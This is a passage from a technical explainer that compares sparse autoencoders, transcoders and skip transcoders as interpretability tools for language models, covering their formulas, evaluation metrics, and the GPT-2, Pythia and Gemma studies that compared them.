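# Transcoders and skip transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

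## How sparse autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders work and how they are scored

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders are small neural networks that mechanistic interpretability researchers train on the activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break its computation into parts a person can understand. Each learns a dictionary of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses its dictionary to reconstruct the model's activations at one point, while a transcoder uses its dictionary to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. A skip transcoder is a transcoder with an added linear path from input to output that bypasses the dictionary.

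Transcoders grew out of SAEs, which came into wide use first. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip path and urged researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. Both conclusions are based mostly on how well a dictionary reproduces activations and how easily a reader can label its entries. But people who study a model's internals usually want to detect a concept, change a behaviour or trace a cause. Whether the early gains carry over to those tasks depends a good deal on what each network computes, what it is compared with and what each score measures.

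### The MLP layer and its neurons

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer brings in information from other positions, and then an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, the feedforward part of the block) processes each position by itself. Both layers add their output to the stream:

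x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In the Pythia models, which several of the comparisons use, the two layers run in parallel and the MLP layer reads x_pre instead.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and uses a second matrix to map those coordinates, called neurons, back to the size of the residual stream. Gemma, Llama and other recent models use a gated version, in which a neuron's value is the product of two linear functions of the input, one of them passed through the nonlinearity. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative.

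Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, called superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A learned dictionary with far more entries than the layer has neurons is meant to separate the concepts again. It is no longer clear, however, that neurons are the wrong units to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and that SAEs did not give a sparser account.

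### Three formulas

The notation below follows McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Network | Input x | Target | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at some point in the model | the same activations, x | x̂ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec |
| Transcoder | input of an MLP layer | MLP(x) | ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec |
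| Skip transcoder | input of an MLP layer | MLP(x) | ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec + W_skip x |

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and its row in the encoder matrix W_enc is its encoder direction. The dot product of this row with x, plus a bias, gives a raw value, and the function σ sets most raw values to zero. The nonzero values are the activations of the active latents. Each activation multiplies its latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and the output is the sum of these scaled columns and the constant vector b_dec. Gemma Scope 2 contains dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. Some SAEs, including the baseline in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), subtract b_dec from x before the encoder. The trained network can be rewritten without this subtraction by including the shift in b_enc, and its output stays the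 same.

Training minimises the squared distance between output and target while limiting the number of active latents. An L1 penalty adds the sum of all activations, times a constant, to the training loss, which penalises each active latent in proportion to its activation. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero.

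According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the L1 penalty also rewards smaller activations even when the same latents stay active. TopK and JumpReLU largely separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strongly they activate. Among the main comparisons, Dunefsky and colleagues used the L1 penalty, Paulo and colleagues used TopK, and McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU, so their figures are not directly comparable.

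The first two formulas have the same right-hand side and differ only in their target. An SAE reconstructs its own input through a few active latents. A transcoder must also reproduce the nonlinear step between the layer's input and output. It is itself an MLP layer, much wider and sparser than the original. The transcoder's task is harder, but each of its latents describes a piece of computation, with a condition on what enters the layer and an effect on what leaves it, and a researcher can trace links from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later one.

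### The case for the linear path

An MLP layer with ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero, acts as a linear map as long as the same neurons stay active. Many neurons can be active at once, so this local map has a high rank, meaning that it maps many independent input directions to many independent output directions. A transcoder is also linear as long as the same latents stay active, but each active latent maps only one input direction to one output direction, so with k active latents the rank is at most k. At k = 32, the sparsest setting that Paulo and colleagues trained, the transcoder's output depends locally on at most 32 directions of an input that has hundreds or thousands.

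Paulo and colleagues added the matrix W_skip because it has no such limit on its rank. But W_skip is the same for every input, so it can supply only the part of the layer's behaviour that all inputs share, and the latents still have to account for whatever changes from one input to the next. McDougall and colleagues give a related reason for the skip term. They say an MLP layer partly carries existing content forward through a rotation or some other linear change, and if the skip term handles this, the decoder can be used mainly for structure that is new or nonlinear.

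A layer with one number in and one number out shows the trade. Let the layer compute

y = 0.8x + 2·max(0, x − 1)

A plain transcoder with ReLU latents can match the function 0.8x + 2·max(0, x − 1) exactly with three latents: max(0, x) with decoder weight 0.8, max(0, −x) with weight −0.8, and max(0, x − 1) with weight 2. It needs separate latents for positive and negative x because a latent's activation cannot go below zero. A skip transcoder sets W_skip to 0.8 and needs only the latent max(0, x − 1), again with weight 2.

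| x | True y | Plain transcoder | Active latents | Skip transcoder | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 × 1 = −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 (skip path) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 (skip path) | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3.6 | 2 | 1.6 (skip path) + 2 × 1 = 3.6 | 1 |

A plain transcoder can represent the same function with only two latents if its decoder bias is 0.8. The latents are max(0, 1 − x) with weight −0.8 and max(0, x − 1) with weight 2.8. One of them is active at every input except x = 1, so the transcoder still uses a latent for the linear part of the function at nearly every input.

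At x = 2, switching off the skip transcoder's only active latent lowers the output from 3.6 to 1.6. The remaining 1.6 passes through W_skip, so switching off latents cannot remove it. In the three-latent version of the plain transcoder, the latent max(0, x) produces that 1.6, and switching it off too brings the output to zero. The skip path reduces the number of latents, but at this input 44% of the output no longer comes from any latent.

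In a real model, W_skip is a large, dense, unlabelled matrix, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. The linear path may be purely beneficial for a researcher who wants to read latents, because it removes latents that would only have passed the input through. But a researcher who tries to suppress a behaviour by switching latents off cannot change what the linear path contributes.

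### Which autoencoder, and which neurons

An SAE compared with a transcoder may be trained on activations from the MLP layer's input, its output or the residual stream after the block, and each choice makes the comparison a different experiment.

SAEs trained on the MLP input have encoder directions in the same space as the transcoder's. Dunefsky and colleagues used these SAEs when human raters compared the readability of latents, because raters see the text on which a latent is active, and only the encoder determines that. The comparison is fair for judging what activates a latent. It doesn't measure how well either network reproduces the layer, because the SAE reconstructs the layer's input rather than predicting its output.

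For their tests of fidelity, Dunefsky and colleagues switched to SAEs on the MLP output, and Paulo and colleagues used MLP-output SAEs throughout. The SAE and the transcoder then reconstruct the same vector, so their errors are directly comparable. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, relies on this. Two differences remain. When researchers insert an MLP-output SAE into the running model, the original MLP layer still runs and the SAE only compresses its output, whereas a transcoder replaces the layer. The SAE's encoder also receives only what this one layer wrote, while the transcoder's encoder receives everything that the residual stream carried into the layer. In a test of whether some latent detects a concept, the transcoder therefore has more information to draw on, regardless of how well it was trained.

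*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, uses residual-stream SAEs as its reference SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 of them, all at layer 8 of Pythia-160M or layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct the sum of everything the model has written to the residual stream so far, and an error in that sum disturbs all later layers at once. McDougall and colleagues found that inserting residual-stream SAEs consistently damaged the model's predictions more than inserting MLP or attention SAEs, although the reconstruction errors were about the same as a share of variance. A transcoder could therefore damage the model less than a residual-stream SAE just because it replaces a smaller part of the model.

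Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder". Leaving aside normalisation and Pythia's parallel layout, the residual stream after the layer is x + MLP(x), and the identity matrix supplies the x. The converted network can replace the block's MLP step, but it does not decompose the residual stream as an SAE does, because x bypasses the latents, which still describe only what the layer adds.

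The model's own neurons are another baseline, and they need no additional training. Nearly all raw neurons are slightly active on every token, so researchers keep only the stronger activations. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a chosen cutoff to zero, because they had observed that stronger activations are easier to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) recommends counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, then keeping only the k strongest units in the layer on each token, with k around 64. Splitting by sign makes sense for gated layers, where the two signs respond to approximately orthogonal input directions. Each unit then has an encoder direction (the sum or difference of the neuron's two input vectors) and a decoder direction (plus or minus its output vector), so the pruned layer has the form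 of a narrow transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B it has 20,480 units per layer, compared with up to 256,000 latents in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

Arora and colleagues note that earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as its neuron baseline. Those coordinates come after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they used the activations inside the layer instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. This matters when reading older claims that neurons perform worse than dictionaries.

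### What the scores count

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. Comparisons of two dictionaries usually hold L0 fixed, because reconstruction tends to improve with more active latents. L0 doesn't count the skip path. Over the three inputs of the worked example, the plain transcoder has an L0 of 1.33 and the skip transcoder 0.33, though both compute the same function. Because L0 is an average, a TopK dictionary, which uses the same number of latents on every token, can have the same L0 as a JumpReLU dictionary, which can vary the number. L0 also doesn't distinguish a dictionary with many rare latents from one in which a few latents are active almost all the time. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty against latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent that was active on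 more than 10% of tokens.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the mean squared error of always predicting the target's mean. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. In the worked example, the skip path without the latent outputs −0.8, 0.4 and 1.6, while the true values are −0.8, 0.4 and 3.6. The squared errors add up to 4, and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to about 10.35, so the FVU is about 0.39. The skip path therefore explains 61% of the variance without any latents, and FVU does not separate this share from the share that latents explain.

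FVU also treats every direction in the output alike, whether or not later layers use it. McDougall and colleagues note that their own FVU figures don't account for an error's downstream effects. The denominator of FVU is the variance of the target, so FVUs for an MLP output and for the residual stream are fractions of different variances.

Loss increase measures how much worse a model predicts text when a transcoder or SAE is substituted into it. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the original model over a large body of text and recorded its cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder, ran the text again and took the difference. For an SAE, the reconstruction replaces the activations. If the model hardly needs the layer, any dictionary will show a small increase, so Dunefsky and colleagues also recorded the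 loss when the layer's output was always its own average, as a worst case for comparison. When a study reports only the raw increase, figures from different layers or models are hard to compare.

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and better predictions on some tokens can cancel worse ones on others. KL divergence compares the two models' whole distributions. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is the right one. The loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼, or about 0.42, because the altered model has swapped the probabilities of the second and third tokens. Researchers also use KL to choose among training runs, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) does for its SAEs.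 McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries on a mixture of squared error and KL, which gives those dictionaries an advantage on KL over ones trained without it.

FVU and KL can rank the same candidates in opposite order. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that thresholded neurons had a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than the trivial guess. After they trained a single linear map on the pruned layer's output, the neurons' KL fell below the transcoders', but their FVU stayed substantially higher. They interpret this to mean that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. Because the map has to be trained, the neurons are no longer quite a training-free baseline.

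Both loss increase and KL also depend on how much of the model the researchers replace. Most of the comparisons swap in one dictionary at one layer. A replacement model swaps out every MLP layer at once, so errors in early layers feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues built one from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for an 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. It agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of a set of test prompts, from which they had excluded easy cases. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models reach the same output by the same mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues test that separately by perturbing latents and comparing the effects in the two models.

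Automated interpretability scores measure how readable latents are. In Paulo and colleagues' version, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) receives 40 short passages on which a latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes an explanation of the latent. The same model then applies the explanation to new passages. In detection, it judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones. Both use 50 passages where the latent is active and 50 where it is not, so guessing scores about 50%. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score measures how well its predictions track the real values.

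Scores depend heavily on which passages go into the test. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a related measure, which checks how well a grader can tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues drew their passages from ten bands of activation strength, which guards against overrating units based only on their strongest activations. McDougall and colleagues add that latents active on fewer tokens tend to score higher, so a difference in how often latents are active can be mistaken for a difference in how meaningful they are.

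These scores evaluate only the encoder side, by testing whether someone can predict when a latent is active. A latent that is easy to explain may still write something obscure into the residual stream, or something that later layers don't use. The skip path has no activation to explain, so it isn't included in the average. If it replaces latents like max(0, x) in the worked example, which are active on half of all inputs and mean very little, the average could rise even though the layer as a whole is no easier to understand.

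An SAE can reconstruct activations better without being easier to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one improved SAE design reconstructed activations better than its baseline, but blinded human raters found its latents about equally interpretable. *SAEBench* reports that larger dictionaries generally improve reconstruction and the interpretability of single latents, but in some designs they are worse at separating one concept from another.

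*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem for all of these scores. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs received similar interpretability and reconstruction scores. A latent can be easy to describe because the text itself has regularities, such as a recurring word, that survive a random transformation. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but insufficient by themselves, and recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on a randomised model.

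## The first comparison, on GPT-2 and Pythia models

Before 2024, other researchers had suggested dictionaries that predict a layer's output, once under the name "MLP stretchers", but nobody had explored the idea in detail. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the first full account in an April forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, and their paper followed in June. They worked with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and two sizes of Pythia, an open family of research models. They wanted transcoders mainly for circuit analysis, which tries to find the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour and the connections between them. They compared transcoders with SAEs largely to check that switching did not worsen sparsity, fidelity or readability, though they had expected some loss.

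### Attribution through an MLP layer

Much early circuit work treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts. A model has few of these, so each contributes to many unrelated behaviours, and a circuit built from them is coarse. SAE latents are finer parts, but the MLP layer gets in the way of connecting them. Suppose one SAE describes the layer's input and another its output, and a researcher wants to know how much latent p on the input side contributes to latent q on the output side. A common estimate uses the layer's local slope, the matrix J(x), which gives the change in output for a small change in input:

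effect of p on q ≈ activation of p × (encoder of q · J(x) · decoder of p)

J(x) depends on how active each neuron is, and therefore on the whole input. For example, the single-input layer y = 0.8x + 2·max(0, x − 1) has a slope of 0.8 below x = 1 and 2.8 above it. A slope measured at x = 0.5 would be too small by a factor of 3.5 at x = 2. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and its slope can differ on every token. Researchers can average the estimate over many prompts, but the average depends on which prompts they choose.

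Dunefsky and colleagues get around this by replacing the layer with a transcoder. Write zᵢ(x) for the activation of latent i in an early layer, dᵢ for its decoder direction and eⱼ for the encoder direction of latent j in a later layer. The early transcoder adds this to the residual stream:

z₁(x) d₁ + z₂(x) d₂ + … + b_dec

Later layers add their own outputs to the stream without erasing this sum, so it is still there when the later transcoder takes its input. Latent j takes the dot product of eⱼ with the whole stream, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The share that comes directly from latent i is therefore

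contribution of i to j = zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is a fixed number that can be computed from the trained weights without running the model.

If latent i has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. On another token, where latent i has an activation of 0.5, the contribution is 0.2, and where latent i is inactive, it is zero. The dot product is 0.4 on every token. These contributions are added to latent j's raw value before the nonlinearity sets low values to zero. If other parts of the model contribute 0.5 on both tokens and latent j's bias is −0.9, the raw value on the first token is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.8, so latent j is active. On the second it is −0.2, so latent j is inactive. The nonlinearity still applies, but it only determines whether each latent is active.

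A researcher can then repeat this step from latent i to find which earlier latents made it active, because its encoder direction lies in the space of its own layer's input. With an SAE on the MLP output, the search stops at latent i because the SAE latent has no counterpart on the input side of the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues automated the search with a greedy algorithm that follows the largest contributions backwards and assembles them into a graph for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues later extended this kind of tracing to graphs of a whole replacement model.

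The formula's second factor is constant only if GPT-2's rescaling of the residual stream before each layer is held fixed, because the scale depends on the input. A contribution from an earlier token to a later one also passes through an attention head and is multiplied by the head's attention weight, which changes with the input too. Dunefsky and colleagues treat these weights as given and do not explain how the head computes them. The fixed number describes the transcoder, so it holds for the original layer only to the extent that the transcoder imitates that layer well. The slope J(x) is exact for one input, whereas the transcoder gives an approximate account that covers all inputs.

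*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the same attribution to models of single-cell data, rather loosely describes SAE latents as input-dependent features and transcoder latents as input-invariant ones. A transcoder latent's activation depends on the input just as much as an SAE latent's does, but the connection between two transcoder latents is the same for every input.

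A strong connection also doesn't mean that the earlier latent often matters. In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues listed the layer-0 latents with the largest fixed connections to one layer-6 latent in GPT-2 small. On one input, a different set of layer-0 latents contributed most because their activations were high. A brief experiment in the post's appendix suggests that the fixed connections are still a decent guide to which latents matter most across many inputs.

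### De-embeddings and a blind case study

The same dot product can score every token in the vocabulary. A model first looks up a vector for each input token in its embedding matrix, and these vectors are the first thing in the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a latent's encoder direction with every vector in the matrix, and call the resulting scores the latent's de-embedding. Each score measures how much that token would directly push the latent towards being active.

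For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text on which the latent was active, Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that it responds to Polish surnames. However, "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, so "surname endings from eastern Europe and nearby" may be more accurate. De-embeddings are most informative in the first layer, where many latents respond to single tokens. In later layers, a latent may depend mainly on the output of other layers, which its de-embedding leaves out.

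To test whether these tools could explain a latent on their own, they picked random latents from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one responded to without seeing the text of any prompt. They could use de-embeddings, fixed connections and the activations on a prompt identified only by number. In most of the nine case studies, they also barred themselves from using the first layer's activations, because those nearly reveal the tokens.

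They describe at length a study of latent 355, which had an activation of 11.91 on token 37 of one prompt. Two first-layer latents that contributed from token 37 itself had de-embeddings full of semicolons. The top tokens in the de-embedding of a latent at token 36 were years such as 1973 and 1967, and the top token for a latent at token 31 was an opening parenthesis. A layer-6 latent contributed from token 35, and its strongest fixed connections came from two first-layer latents, one for eastern European surnames and the other for English ones. From this they guessed that latent 355 responds to semicolons inside parenthetical citations. The guess was right, as the text that activated the latent most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

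This is good evidence that the connections carry information about when a latent is active. But the test used text where the latent was strongly active, and Dunefsky and colleagues did not repeat it with SAE latents, so it cannot show how much of the success is due to transcoders.

### A hundred latents rated by hand

Dunefsky and colleagues directly compared the readability of transcoder and SAE latents at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They drew 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input, shuffled them, and looked at the web text passages that activated each latent most. They recorded whether they could see a pattern, and checked which network each latent came from only after rating all 100.

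| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A gap of three latents is weak evidence of a real difference. The shares are 82% for the transcoder and 76% for the SAE, and with 50 latents on each side the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from an SAE advantage of 10 points to a transcoder advantage of 22. Dunefsky and colleagues claimed only that the two kinds of latent were about equally interpretable, which is reasonable, though there could also be a moderate difference in either direction with so few latents. They rated the latents themselves, on one layer of one model, and looked only at the strongest activations, where most units seem most interpretable.

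A less prominent count from the same exercise shows a larger gap. Dunefsky and colleagues marked some of the interpretable latents as "context-free", meaning they seemed to respond to a single token wherever it appeared. The transcoder had 6 of these and the SAE had 16. The remaining interpretable latents, 35 in the transcoder and 22 in the SAE, had patterns that depended on context, and a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance alone. One possible reason is that the SAE has to reconstruct everything in the layer's input, including the identity of the current token, while the transcoder needs only the parts of the input that affect the layer's output. If so, the gap reflects the choice of SAE more than SAEs in general, and an SAE on the MLP output might not show it. The forum post's earlier survey of 30 latents from a GPT-2 small transcoder found 5 single-token latents and 1 with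 no visible pattern, but it had no SAE for comparison.

### Loss at a given sparsity

For the fidelity tests, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on layer 15 of both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They changed the strength of the L1 penalty to vary the dictionaries' L0, put each dictionary into the model, and measured the loss on the same 3.2 million tokens of web text. Plotting loss against L0 gives a curve for each kind of dictionary, and the lower curve is better.

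The transcoder curve was level with or below the SAE curve in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues described the GPT-2 small curves as approximately the same, with transcoders slightly ahead.

The differences are small in absolute terms. The loss axis for GPT-2 small runs from about 3.60 to 3.68 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and the axes for the Pythia models cover similarly narrow ranges. In the worst case, where the layer's output is fixed at its average, the loss is roughly 0.1 nats higher than the intact model's, which means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, in the geometric mean. The gap is this small because these models can do without any one of these layers fairly well, so a transcoder that closes part of it improves the predictions by a few percent at most.

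The apparent trend with model size also rests on little data. The plots show 14 trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small, 8 for Pythia-410M, and 6 for Pythia-1.4B. Three models from two families, at one layer each, are not enough to establish a trend.

Dunefsky and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, because they lacked the computing power for a separate search. The SAEs may therefore have trained at a poor learning rate, and because the curves are so close, better-tuned SAEs might have overtaken the transcoders. A later comparison on Gemma 2, a newer model, put the SAEs ahead. The result on GPT-2 small and Pythia still shows that predicting a layer's output is not noticeably harder for a sparse dictionary than compressing it.

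Circuit analysis needs transcoders at many layers at once. In one test reported in the forum post, replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. With the first and last layers left in place, the loss was 4.06. The 0.64-nat increase from replacing all 12 roughly halves the probability of the correct token and is far larger than the increase from any single replacement. Dunefsky and colleagues called this decent fidelity, but they gave no figure for SAEs at every layer.

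### The greater-than circuit

The most detailed test of transcoders on a known behaviour uses a greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns most of its probability to two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already traced how it does this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Their metric, the probability difference, is the total probability of all years after the start year minus the total probability of the rest. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 prompts.

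"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" found that a handful of attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and that MLP layers 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for later years. Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 hardly affected the task. No single neuron could perform the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales one fixed pattern of boosts across the possible years, and the correct pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the comparison, and adding more made it sharper.

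A transcoder latent has the same limitation, since it too writes along one fixed direction. The question is whether the computation divides more cleanly among a few latents than among neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues first ran their circuit search on a single prompt. It gave most weight to latents in MLP 10, which received their input from earlier latents through head 1 of layer 9, one of the heads that Hanna and colleagues had found by other means. Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the MLP 10 latents whose activations varied most. From these, they followed the fixed connections back through the same head to first-layer latents whose top de-embedding tokens included two-digit numbers. They had not expected this, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

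They also computed how much each latent raises the score of every possible end year. The three latents that varied most had their highest de-embedding scores for start years where the latent boosts later years and suppresses earlier ones. This suggests that each latent responds to a range of start years and raises the scores of the years just after that range.

Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the 100 latents and the 100 neurons of MLP 10 with the most variable activations. They kept only the top k of one kind, set everything else in the layer to zero, and measured the probability difference. Below 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of latents recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added latent 5315, the 24th on the list. They found that this latent boosts all the years about equally and suggested that this might explain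 the drop. That explanation seems incomplete, because an equal boost leaves the years' relative odds unchanged and shouldn't lower the probability difference. A slightly larger boost for earlier years might lower it. They also reported a curve without latent 5315, which looks better, but they removed the latent after seeing the harm it did. Even then, the transcoder did not reach the full performance of the original model.

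The plot's vertical axis runs only from 0.65 to 0.85 and includes the model with MLP 10 removed entirely, so most of the behaviour survives without the layer. This is compatible with Hanna and colleagues' finding that MLPs 9 and 11 also favour later years. The ranking method may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage. Hanna and colleagues chose neurons by measured effect on the answer, while Dunefsky and colleagues chose them by variance, and a neuron can vary a great deal across these prompts without affecting the predicted year. This comparison did not include an SAE either, so it supports transcoders only over neurons, selected in one way, on one task.

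Goodfire, an interpretability company, returned to the task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using cross-layer transcoders with 49,152 latents per layer and an L0 of 79. The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and studied its most influential latents. Several favoured later years, but one of these promoted years above 60 regardless of the start year, so it would push towards 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the start year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence on one of the predicted years, favoured small numbers and so worked against the correct answer. There were also latents for even numbers and for multiples of five, with no clear counterpart among the neurons Hanna and colleagues described.

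Goodfire judged this account somewhat less clean than the neuron account, though it took much less manual work. The researchers selected all their latents on a single prompt, and they suggest that pooling many prompts might remove some of the distractors. Their method of scoring each latent's effect on the output may also be poorly suited to cross-layer transcoders, because it scores each latent in isolation even though each one writes to several layers.

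## The skip transcoder study on four language models

In early 2025, about six months after Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders and SAEs roughly equal, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose claimed that transcoders were clearly better. They trained dictionaries on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, and reported that transcoder latents were easier to explain than those of SAEs trained on the MLP output. They also reported that the skip path improved reconstruction without making the latents harder to explain. Their advice to switch from SAEs to transcoders depends on both findings, and the evidence for each has gaps.

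### Training setup

Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs on the MLP output, plain transcoders and skip transcoders. All used TopK with k set to 32, 64 or 128, had between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and were trained on 8 billion tokens. Because two TopK dictionaries with the same k have the same L0, the study avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison on GPT-2 and Pythia, which needed a sparsity penalty tuned for each kind of network.

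A skip transcoder starts training with W_dec and W_skip set to zero and b_dec set to the layer's mean output. At first, it therefore outputs this mean for every input, and its FVU is 1. The encoder's gradient passes through W_dec, so the first training step changes the decoder and W_skip but not the encoder. Because a linear map is easy to fit, the skip path may explain its share of the variance early, before the latents have settled.

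The skip path makes a Pythia-160M transcoder with 32,768 latents only 1.2% larger. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so W_skip has about 590,000 entries, while the encoder and decoder together have about 50 million parameters.

Paulo and colleagues trained plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M, the smallest of the four models. On the other three, they compared an SAE with a skip transcoder, which differs from the SAE both in what it predicts and in having a linear path. A gap between the two on Gemma 2 2B, for instance, could come from either difference.

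### The plain transcoder reconstructs worse than the SAE

On Pythia-160M, where all three networks exist, the plain transcoder damaged the model's predictions more than the SAE did.

| k | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, plain transcoder | Transcoder relative to SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 12% larger |
| 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 85% larger |

These figures are plausibly percentages of the model's original loss, not nats. Replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a model of about the same size, raised its loss by only 0.64 nats, so replacing one layer of Pythia-160M should not raise its loss by twice as much. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a loss of 3.19 nats for Pythia-160M on text from its training corpus. The increases would therefore be about 0.035 nats for the SAE and 0.039 for the transcoder at k = 32, and 0.025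 and 0.047 at k = 64. In the worst of the four cases, the model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability.

The differences are small, but they contradict the idea that transcoders are simply better. They also conflict with Dunefsky and colleagues' curves for larger Pythia models, where plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which could explain the reversal if it handicapped their SAEs. The two studies also used different layers, model sizes and sparsity methods, so the learning rate may not be the only reason.

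The transcoder with 64 active latents has a larger loss increase than the one with 32, which is odd because more active latents should improve reconstruction of the layer. Either one of these transcoders trained badly or the measurement is noisy, so the exact size of the gap at k = 64 is not very reliable.

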